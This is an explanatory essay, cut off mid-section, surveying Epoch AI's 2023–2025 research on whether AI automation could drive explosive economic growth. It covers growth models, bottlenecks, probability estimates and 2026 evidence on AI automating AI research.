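# Epoch AI's work on AI automation and explosive economic growth, 2023 to 2025

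## Economic growth, human labour and the question Epoch took up

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that studies the progress of artificial intelligence and its likely effects on the economy. Between 2023 and 2025, its researchers investigated whether the world economy would grow about ten times faster than it does today if AI became able to do the work that people now do.

The measure of growth here is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. At 30 percent it would double in a little over two and a half years. After a decade at that rate, the world would produce almost fourteen times as much as at the start, compared with about a third more at today's rate. No large economy has come near such a pace. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced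 AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that even China never sustained more than 10 percent while it was catching up with richer countries.

Economists who write about this call it explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Epoch researchers Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define growth as explosive when GWP in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare output with its earlier peak rather than with the previous year so that a quick recovery from a disaster that halves output does not count.

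### Why labour holds growth back

An economy produces its output from capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour, and technology, meaning know-how in general. An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because a country that produces more can set more aside for new machines, but human labour is not, because rich countries do not get more workers by getting richer. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the 2023 review, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot easily be scaled up along with the economy.

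Capital cannot make up for this by itself. Davidson imagines adding more and more good laptops around the world. Output would rise at first, then level off because nobody would be left to use the extra machines. If the number of workers doubles along with the machines, the economy can build and staff a copy of every factory, so output doubles. Economists call this constant returns to scale.

An idea, such as a new solar panel design, only has to be invented once, and two factories can use it as easily as one. An economy that doubles its workers and machines and also improves its technology therefore more than doubles its output. This is called increasing returns to scale. If output can be reinvested to increase all three inputs (workers, machines and technology), each doubling of output leads to a more than proportional rise in the next round, and growth keeps accelerating.

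There is a brake on this, because ideas get harder to find. Semi-endogenous growth models, which go back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, build the brake in: research drives growth, but each further 1 percent of progress takes more research than the last. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give the resulting rate of steady productivity growth as

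g = λn / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. The parameter λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do, and φ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. They cite an estimate of −2.1 for φ, from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With λ at 1, the research workforce then has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to lift productivity by 1 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, productivity growth dwindles towards zero.

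Together, these pieces give a tidy account of economic history. In the data Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. For most of that time food was scarce, so more output kept more people alive, which made labour accumulable. More people had more ideas, which raised output again, and growth accelerated.

From about 1880, birth rates in the richest countries fell while incomes kept rising, a change called the demographic transition. The loop broke because extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. On this view, even that rate depends on a growing supply of researchers, so Davidson thinks growth will quite likely decline slowly unless AI prevents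 it.

AI could restore the feedback loop between output and labour that existed before 1880. If firms could buy machines able to do any job a person does, for less than a person's wage, higher output could again lead to more labour, this time through more AI systems rather than more people. Some of these AI workers would do research, and their ideas would raise output, which would pay for more AI workers.

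Researchers dispute how well this story fits the past. Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth stresses a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, which suggests a single step up in the growth rate rather than a long acceleration. The evidence is thin and mixed. Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE. The loop would produce this pattern, but five cases are few, and Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. When David Roodman fitted an increasing-returns model to the GWP record, growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, which counts against the story. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain.

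Other economists treat institutions as the deeper cause of growth. If they are right, adding workers may achieve less than the loop implies. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this, but find the basic mechanism persuasive even if it is a poor account of history. Their view of the mechanism seems fair, since firms could build AI workers regardless of what started the Industrial Revolution. But if the mechanism explains past growth poorly, nobody can say that the same process has already happened once with people.

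### Substitution and bottlenecks

So far the machine could do every job. Much depends on what happens if it can do only some of them.

In a simple example, an economy produces only houses, and building them takes two tasks, drawing plans and laying bricks. AI learns to draw plans, and there are now a hundred times as many of them, while the number of bricklayers stays the same. The number of extra houses built depends on the extent to which better planning can make up for scarce bricklaying. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, builders will use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

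At σ = 0 the two tasks go together in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes, to borrow an example from Trammell and Korinek. The extra plans are then useless. The standard formula, with equal weight on the two tasks, gives these results for other values:

| σ | Houses built, with 100 times the plans | With unlimited plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many | no limit |
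| 2 | about 30 times as many | no limit |

In the first row, bricklaying is a bottleneck, a task that stays scarce and so limits total output however abundant the other task becomes. Automating the plans has a level effect, raising output once, by a factor of two at most. After that, output can grow only as fast as bricklaying improves. Economists often express the same thing with a related parameter, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1.

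Jones (2026) gives computing as a real example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls such tasks weak links and expects them to slow any acceleration until AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

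The idea had appeared earlier in economic research on AI and growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They show that when tasks depend on each other, growth can stay steady even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. But if machines take over every research task, output in their model becomes infinite in finite time. No real economy could do this, but the result suggests how strong the feedback would be.

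In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek survey dozens of such results. They conclude in the revised version that automating all production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not. They decline to say how likely these outcomes are.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson did give numerical estimates in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a chance of about 80 percent that AI would push GWP growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave good grounds for dismissing such a figure.

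Davidson began with two trends that lead to opposite forecasts. Income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, which suggests that steady growth will continue. Growth in gross world product has risen over 10,000 years, and Roodman's model, fitted to that record, gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson did not trust the second forecast as it stood, because it assumes that population still rises with output. So he took the standard growth models and added "AI robots", each able to replace a worker at lower cost. With realistic parameters, most of the models then produced explosive growth. He also considered objections, and took most seriously the possibility of bottlenecks and the lack of any sign of explosive growth in today's economy.

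In his main text, he claimed only that the probability of explosive growth this century was above 10 percent. In an appendix, he estimated a probability of about 30 percent that a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, would see GWP per head grow by more than 30 percent a year. He put the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI able to do anything a top human worker could do remotely, at about 45 percent by 2080. Given AI with that kind of impact, he saw an 80 percent chance of a strong tendency towards explosive growth, and a 25 percent chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Together these figures give a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives, and 27 percent overall. He added a small chance of explosive growth without such AI, which brings the total close to 30 percent.

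Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's 30 percent probability of explosive growth as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. In Davidson's text that probability is unconditional, and the conditional one is twice as high. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth is also easier to meet than Davidson's, because it requires only a single year of 30 percent growth in total gross world product (GWP).

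Davidson acknowledges that none of these numbers is firm. He writes that on another day he might have said 15 percent or 60. Economists would probably have given much lower numbers. In a 2018 survey of experts on growth to 2100, none saw even a 10 percent chance that average growth per head would exceed 6 percent a year. They were not asked about explosive growth or prompted to think about AI, so their answers may be a poor guide to growth in a world with AI workers. Davidson's least reliable estimate is probably the 25 percent for bottlenecks, because he says he had done very little research on them.

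### Epoch's work and its authors

Bottlenecks were among the main things Epoch's researchers then tried to quantify. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the group in 2022 according to Fortune, and his colleague Ege Erdil published a review of the arguments in 2023. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Open Philanthropy supported the work and Davidson commented on it, so the review is not a wholly independent check on his report. Davidson also published a model in 2023 of how quickly AI might take over human tasks. On 21 March 2025, Epoch AI released *GATE*, a simulation that links spending on AI to automation and output. Users can change its assumptions in an online version.

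Less than four weeks later, on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a company, Mechanize. Besiroglu and Erdil were leaving Epoch for it, and Matthew Barnett, the third founder, had already left. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do jobs, and its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy". The founders described their market as all the wages paid in the world, around $60 trillion a year, and said that automating all labour would probably bring explosive growth. Some people who worry about AI were furious, and Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

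The move matters to readers of the research because two of its authors now had a financial stake in one answer to the question they had studied. Readers can check their equations more easily than their judgements about how soon AI will be able to do most jobs or how firmly governments will regulate it, and the odds they gave depend heavily on those judgements. The 2023 review preceded the company by more than a year, and its conclusions may have led them to start it.

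## Three ways AI workers could multiply the growth rate

In the July 2024 version of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu base three arguments on the fact that an economy could use its output to make more AI workers. These workers could speed up the discovery of new ideas. The number of AI workers could also grow very fast, even without new discoveries. And if AI took over most tasks within a few years, output could make a single large jump.

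### Faster discovery of new ideas

Because money could buy AI workers as well as machines, Erdil and Besiroglu count both as a single stock of capital, K, and write output as

Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology. If K rises by 1 percent, output rises by β percent. Under constant returns to scale, β is 1. It is lower if something else, such as land, stays scarce.

Technology improves through spending on research, I:

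growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and λ is the same as in Trammell and Korinek's formula. Here φ is 1 minus theirs, so a higher φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1 becomes 3.1. If research spending keeps growing by 1 percent a year, technology eventually grows by λ/φ percent a year, or about 0.32 percent on that estimate.

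Suppose that output is growing by 10 percent a year and that the economy always invests the same shares of it. K then comes to grow by 10 percent a year too, and technology by 3.2 percent. With β at 1, output grows by the sum of the two, 13.2 percent, which is more than the 10 percent it started with. The extra output pays for still faster growth in K and in research, so growth keeps accelerating. With β at 0.68, K contributes only 6.8 percent, the sum is exactly 10, and growth holds steady. With a lower β, growth fades. The general condition for acceleration is

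λ/φ + β > 1

Today's economy does not grow explosively because the same sum is well below 1. As long as people do the work, K includes only machines and buildings, whose exponent is about 0.3. Adding 0.32 gives about 0.62.

When the condition holds, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. The condition doesn't determine how long the acceleration takes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, the growth rate rises in proportion to a power of output. If β and λ are both 1, that power is about 0.24, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 18 percent, for example from 3 percent a year to about 3.5. An economy that started at 3 percent would need more than a century to reach 30 percent, while one that started at 10 percent would need a little under 30 years. For explosive growth to arrive soon, AI workers must therefore be cheap enough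 to lift growth well above today's rate at the start.

### A fast-growing stock of AI workers

How cheap they must be is the subject of a second model, in which technology never improves:

Y = AL^α K^(1−α)

L is now the number of workers, human or artificial, and K is all other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu set α at 0.7, so 1 percent more workers yield 0.7 percent more output. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it in other capital and in AI workers, which cost c dollars each in chips and electricity. The economy grows fastest if 70 percent of the investment goes to AI workers.

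To put numbers on this, they fit the model to the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. Ignoring wear and tear, the long-run growth rate comes to

g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Growth therefore reaches 30 percent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost of an AI worker is based on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, enough hardware for one worker would have cost about $15,000 at the time. At that cost, every dollar invested in the mix of AI workers and machines yields about $1.50 of output a year. An economy that saves a fifth of its output reinvests 30 cents for every dollar already invested, and so grows by 30 percent a year. Western countries have saved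 about a fifth of their output in the past, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more.

The result depends heavily on the cost estimate. If the brain does 10^16 FLOP per second, towards the upper end of Carlsmith's range, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow explosively. If it saved only a fifth, it would grow by 6 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at current prices. But they note that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. After ten years at that rate, the $150,000 worker would cost less than $10,000.

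Several costs are missing from the basic calculation. The table shows how much some of them matter, using the same formulas.

| Assumptions | Share of output the economy must save for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|
| AI worker costs $15,000 | 0.2 |
| The same, but chips and machines lose 30 percent of their value a year | 0.4 |
| The same as the first row, but investment takes effect with an average delay of about three years | 0.4 |
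| The same as the first row, but each worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 0.8 |
| AI worker costs $150,000 | 1.0 |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because the $15,000 figure assumes that chips last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu say that delays can safely be ignored, since growth would still be about 60 percent of what it would otherwise be. But in their own example, this lowers growth from 30 percent to less than 19, which no longer counts as explosive. The robot row uses their figure for an industrial welding robot. This row overstates the problem, since many jobs need no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper, but the cost of physical work clearly can't be estimated from chips alone.

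The price of chips could also rise. The calculation assumes a fixed price, but at $15,000 per AI worker, it would cost $2.7 trillion to match the number of people working in the United States in 2019. Orders on that scale would push the price up. On the other hand, developers can train an AI system once and then run as many copies as they have chips for, so they can choose to copy only their best AI workers. Software might also become more efficient than the brain.

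Costs have fallen quickly since the review. According to *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI's collection of its recent research, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The group also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. These figures make a large AI workforce easier to imagine, but the growth model requires AI that can replace a person in any job, and agents cannot yet do that. Falling prices for tests that AI already passes do not show how much such a worker would cost.

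Doubling the AI population would also double output without adding consumers, as doubling the human population does. The same number of people would have to find uses for twice as much, and without new technology they may soon have all the existing goods they want. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, and expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest in their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times without new inventions, provided there were enough resources.

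### A one-time jump from partial automation

Both of these models assume that AI can do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which AI can do most tasks, while people must still do a share f of them. The tasks depend on each other, so ρ is negative. If AI supplies the automated tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

In the house-building example, with half the tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), unlimited plans doubled the number of houses. If the people who drew the plans then learn to lay bricks, the number of bricklayers doubles and the number of houses doubles again, for a total factor of 4, as the formula gives.

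With f at 0.1, humans still do a tenth of tasks. Unlimited AI work on the others raises output tenfold, and moving all human workers into the remaining tasks raises it tenfold again, for a 100-fold increase in total. This is a level effect, but it raises the growth rate during the transition by an amount that depends on how long the transition takes.

| With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1 | Total rise in output | Growth if it takes 10 years | Growth if it takes 20 years |
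|---|---|---|---|
| Workers move freely to the remaining tasks | 100-fold | 58 percent a year | 26 percent a year |
| Workers cannot move | 10-fold | 26 percent a year | 12 percent a year |

These rates are averages, and the rise would probably be uneven, so growth could pass 30 percent in some years even where the average is lower. The speed of automation still matters as much as its extent. To average at least 30 percent a year, a 100-fold rise must be complete within about 17 years, and a tenfold rise within about nine.

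The other large assumption is that AI can do unlimited work. If AI increases the work done on automated tasks 100-fold, the total rise with free movement is about 53-fold. If the increase is tenfold, the total rise is also tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people working in the United States. So the jump could not have happened with the chips that existed then, even if the software had been ready.

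They describe this as a worst-case argument because it works even if people keep some essential jobs, but they trust it less than the other two, partly because nobody knows a realistic value for f. They expect f to be small because they expect AI workers to be cheap. If AI workers turn out to be expensive, firms will keep people in many more jobs, which would weaken both this argument and the previous one.

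### Whether research or ordinary work comes first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Their company, Mechanize, set out to serve the market for this kind of automation. They disagree with some of the best-known people in AI, who expect research to be the main route to growth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else".

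Their first evidence is from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, roughly a fifth, to private and public research. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more ordinary work than research to automate.

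This accounting probably understates the contribution of research. Without new technology, extra capital soon stops being useful, as with Davidson's laptops, so some of the growth that statisticians attribute to capital would not have happened without research. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that their figures may understate the value of research because its benefits often go to other firms. But they point out that even by the estimate from Bloom and colleagues, 1 percent more research raises output only about half as much as 1 percent more labour.

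They also object that this estimate assumes, without support, that research causes all productivity growth. The objection also applies to the 2023 review, which takes its figure of 0.32 from the same source. If research causes only half of productivity growth, as the essay's figures imply, λ/φ falls to about 0.16 and β must exceed 0.84 for growth to accelerate. An economy where doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output would still meet this condition, but by a smaller margin. Learning on the job might make up some of the difference, since a larger economy gains more experience.

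The argument that AI will automate research before other work is strongest for research on AI itself. AI systems doing this research could improve their own software, so that the same chips could run more of them, or better ones, which would improve the software further. This loop is often called a software-only singularity. Most AI research takes place on computers, so AI could plausibly take it over before it can nurse a patient or fit a kitchen. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts this kind of automation at the centre of its forecast, and notes that most economists who study AI leave it out. In the usual version of this scenario, highly capable AI then works out how to build robots as skilled as people, and the rest of the economy is automated too.

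Erdil and Barnett think the loop would be about as likely as not if it needed only researchers. But AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which take computing power. If ideas and experiments depend on each other, a shortage of chips will soon limit what additional AI researchers can achieve. No good estimate exists of how strong this dependence is, so Erdil and Barnett use as a guide the elasticity of substitution of 0.7 that Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weight on researchers and computing power, even unlimited researchers would then achieve only about five times as much as today's researchers do with the same chips. AI research may differ from manufacturing, and this limit would disappear at an elasticity of 1 or more.

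Their remaining argument is that research takes more than reasoning. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six. By the time AI can do all 14, they expect it to have already taken over many jobs that are more routine. This is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, which doesn't involve this kind of lab work. To extend the argument to AI research, they would need a similar list of tasks for the people who train AI models.

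In a podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu similarly thought an explosion of self-improving AI implausible, yet were convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two. The dispute is thus partly about whether AI will automate research or ordinary work first. If research comes first, most people could see little change in their jobs until shortly before growth takes off. Automating ordinary work first would cause years of visible job losses before then, giving governments more time to react.

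### AI's effect on AI research in 2026

AI companies are automating part of their own research, which gives some evidence about the loop. AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and later 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* PulseAugur's news summary *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science* adds that Anthropic measured an eightfold rise in its engineers' output.

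Faster coding has not sped up research to the same degree. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes at the lab still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

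That article also covers a remark that seems to conflict with the report. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. He also linked it to a faster schedule, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself. A few days earlier, in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, Faisal (2026) had reported him saying that AI agents controlled part of the lab's computing power and used it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu said then that full recursive self-improvement was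 still far away.

The report and the remark can both be right. AI may contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays about the same, perhaps because the remaining steps take as long as before or because each advance is harder than the last. The lab may also have sped up after completing the report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and a run of releases is weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release models more often without improving them any faster, so the report is better evidence for the period it covers.

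The bottleneck argument implies an effect of roughly this size. Suppose that AI research consists of coding and everything else, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. An eightfold rise in coding makes research only about 1.8 times as productive, and further gains in coding add almost nothing. The evidence so far fits Erdil and Barnett's doubts about a software-only singularity fairly well. The order of events they expected looks less well supported, because AI has taken over much of the coding at leading labs without first replacing workers across the rest of the economy.

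## What could keep growth below 30 percent a year

Even AI that could do nearly every job might not produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons it might not, and judge how likely each is to prevent it once AI can widely replace human labour. On their scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 percent, and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
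|---|---|
| Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely |
| AI systems do not reliably do what people want | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research turns out to be harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services that other people produce | Very unlikely |
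| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit output | Very unlikely |

Most of these obstacles would either leave some tasks to people or spread the change over so many years that growth never reached 30 percent a year.

### Tasks that stay with people

People pay to watch human chess champions even though computers play better. Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, discussed similar cases with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection*, a debate that Asterisk magazine published in June 2023. Clancy pointed out that people still go to concerts and that many prefer lessons in person. People may also insist that humans make the final decisions in politics and law.

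If people still do some tasks, those tasks limit how much output can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu use the level-effect formula from their argument about partial automation to estimate how much output could still rise. In their pessimistic case, people keep 25 percent of tasks and ρ is −2 (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.33), and output rises eightfold. They consider a human share of 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of 0.7 more realistic, and estimate that output would then rise 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

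The eightfold rise in output means growth above 30 percent a year only if it happens within about eight years. It also depends on workers whose jobs AI takes over moving freely into the remaining tasks. If they cannot, output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ), which here is only 2, and it would have to double in under three years for growth to pass 30 percent. Retraining a large part of the workforce could easily take longer than that.

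The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters as much as the human share. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range, 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Substitution between tasks may be harder, because firms can respond to higher wages by giving more tasks to machines. Capital may therefore replace labour fairly easily even where one task is a poor replacement for another. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the two kinds of substitution separately in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The pessimistic case becomes the realistic one if the elasticity between tasks is well below Erdil and Besiroglu's range.

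Matthew Barnett is more optimistic in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025). He used GPT-4o to sort the tasks in an American database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. He then assumed that AI would multiply remote work 100 to 1,000 times and that half of the displaced workers would move to other tasks. US output roughly doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if it is 10, which Barnett thinks is more likely.

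Much of his evidence for easy substitution comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. But the tasks that moved home were the easiest to move, and nurses and warehouse workers still had to work in person. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well remote work can replace the remaining tasks. An elasticity that fits a modest shift also may not hold for a 1,000-fold increase, because firms would use up the easy substitutions first.

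Charles Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of all economic inputs, might raise output by just 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The standard formula gives the same figure if the elasticity is 0.2 and displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise 2.4-fold. Jones assumes that more of the economy is automated than Barnett does, so the gap between his 19 percent and Barnett's tenfold must come from their assumptions about substitution and retraining.

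Jones and Tonetti also disagree with the 2023 review about how automation raises output. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that once AI can do a task, it supplies unlimited work on that task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch adds nothing at first. Output rises later because machines keep improving faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data. They estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, American productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

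In the model's projections, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy behaves like the computer sector, where automation has been fast, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only after the last tasks have been automated.

These results are preliminary and rest on what the authors call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year. The slow scenario is also compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's main claim, because it implies that people will still be doing essential work in 2075, and the claim is about what happens once AI can do that work.

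### What people want to buy

Growth in total output is an average of the growth in each product's output, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it. Suppose half of all spending goes to software, whose output doubles every year, and half to personal care, whose output grows by 2 percent a year. Total growth is then 51 percent. But as software gets cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it. If that share falls to a tenth, total growth drops below 12 percent, even though software output still doubles every year.

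Clancy expects something like this in the parts of the economy that AI transforms. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond adds that even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own, so a collector with a hundred cars cannot drive them all.

This objection is strongest when AI improves some products and not others. If AI can do every job, the products that improve slowly are mainly those that people want other people to provide, and the formula for tasks that stay human already covers them. Erdil and Besiroglu can also repeat their point that most people live far below the standard of the richest, which leaves room for years of very fast growth. Hammond's objection is stronger against the idea that such growth could last for generations.

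He also doubts that an economy could keep reinvesting its output in more machines. He argues that profits would collapse if owners did so without anyone buying the products. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation pushes down wages, workers save less, and the stock of capital shrinks. That would undermine the AI-worker model, which needs an economy to save at least a fifth of its output. But automation could also concentrate income among people who save a large share of it, so total saving might rise.

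Official statistics might miss the growth. Erdil and Besiroglu find little sign that governments in rich countries systematically underestimate output. Counting free online content, for example, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. They add that such an error would matter little to them, since the physical change would be just as real. That is reasonable, but they define explosive growth by measured output, so a large enough error would still make their forecast wrong.

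### Land, energy and the pace of building

Some resource must eventually limit growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether that would happen before growth reached 30 percent a year. They estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. People have built on about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, which they round to about 100-fold.

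If each unit of output kept needing as much land and energy as it does now, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would run out of land in about 16 years and energy in about 26. Explosive growth could therefore begin within these limits, but it could not last for many decades without large gains in efficiency. The limits that Erdil and Besiroglu call fundamental, such as the speed of light, are much further off.

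They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one important new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. From this they derive a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. They settle on a lower figure because output today responds strongly enough to extra labour and capital to meet their condition for acceleration. But this evidence comes from an economy that can still get more land and energy fairly easily, and it may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

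A more immediate problem is how fast anyone could build the power stations, mines and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its peak. They argue that explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate, and that AI would help with the building.

Hammond replies that China started from a low base. He compares its growth to a car going from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds, which a passenger can survive, and explosive growth to going from 60 to 600 in the same time. China could also buy machines and copy methods already developed elsewhere, while a world economy growing at 30 percent would have no other economy to copy. AI workers might make up for this, but China's record doesn't show that they would. Delays in investment could also keep growth below 30 percent.

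### How long automation might take

AI may learn some tasks decades after others, and general physical work could well come last. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that detailed studies of AI progress do not support such a long wait. These studies compare the computation needed to train AI that noticeably affects the economy with the computation needed to train AI that can automate all of it. The largest plausible gap in any of the studies is about ten orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu expect better chips, better software and more spending to close even that gap within 30 to 40 years.

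Such a delay could still prevent explosive growth. If output rises 10,000-fold, growth averages 36 percent a year over 30 years, but 26 percent over 40. If it rises 100-fold, growth averages only 17 percent a year over 30 years and 12 percent over 40.

Their better reply is that growth would be uneven. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of all tasks each year, ρ is −1 and workers move freely between tasks. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the year the human share of tasks falls from 50 to 49 percent, and 31 percent in the year it falls from 8 to 7 percent. Even very slow automation therefore leads to explosive growth if it is almost completed and there are enough chips. In this example, however, growth doesn't exceed 30 percent until more than 90 years after the start.

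Clancy doubts that automation will go so smoothly. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as the time crops take to grow and patients take to respond to a drug. An AI system may also have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. Clancy finds these answers speculative. He expects the bottlenecks together to slow growth, though he does not think any one of them would be enough.

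Slow progress in robotics could limit growth. In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett wrote that general-purpose robotics had lagged behind AI for language and vision, and that robots able to clean a whole suburban home still seemed years away. He therefore thought AI might take over much knowledge work before physical jobs. By his count, about two thirds of tasks would then still need people. With ρ at −1 and workers free to move to the remaining tasks, automating the other third would raise output about 2.3-fold. Growth would exceed 30 percent a year only if that increase happened within about three years.

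### Regulation and unreliable AI

Governments could slow AI by limiting the training of advanced systems, which takes large and visible data centres, or by restricting what AI may do, for example by requiring a human doctor to approve its medical decisions.

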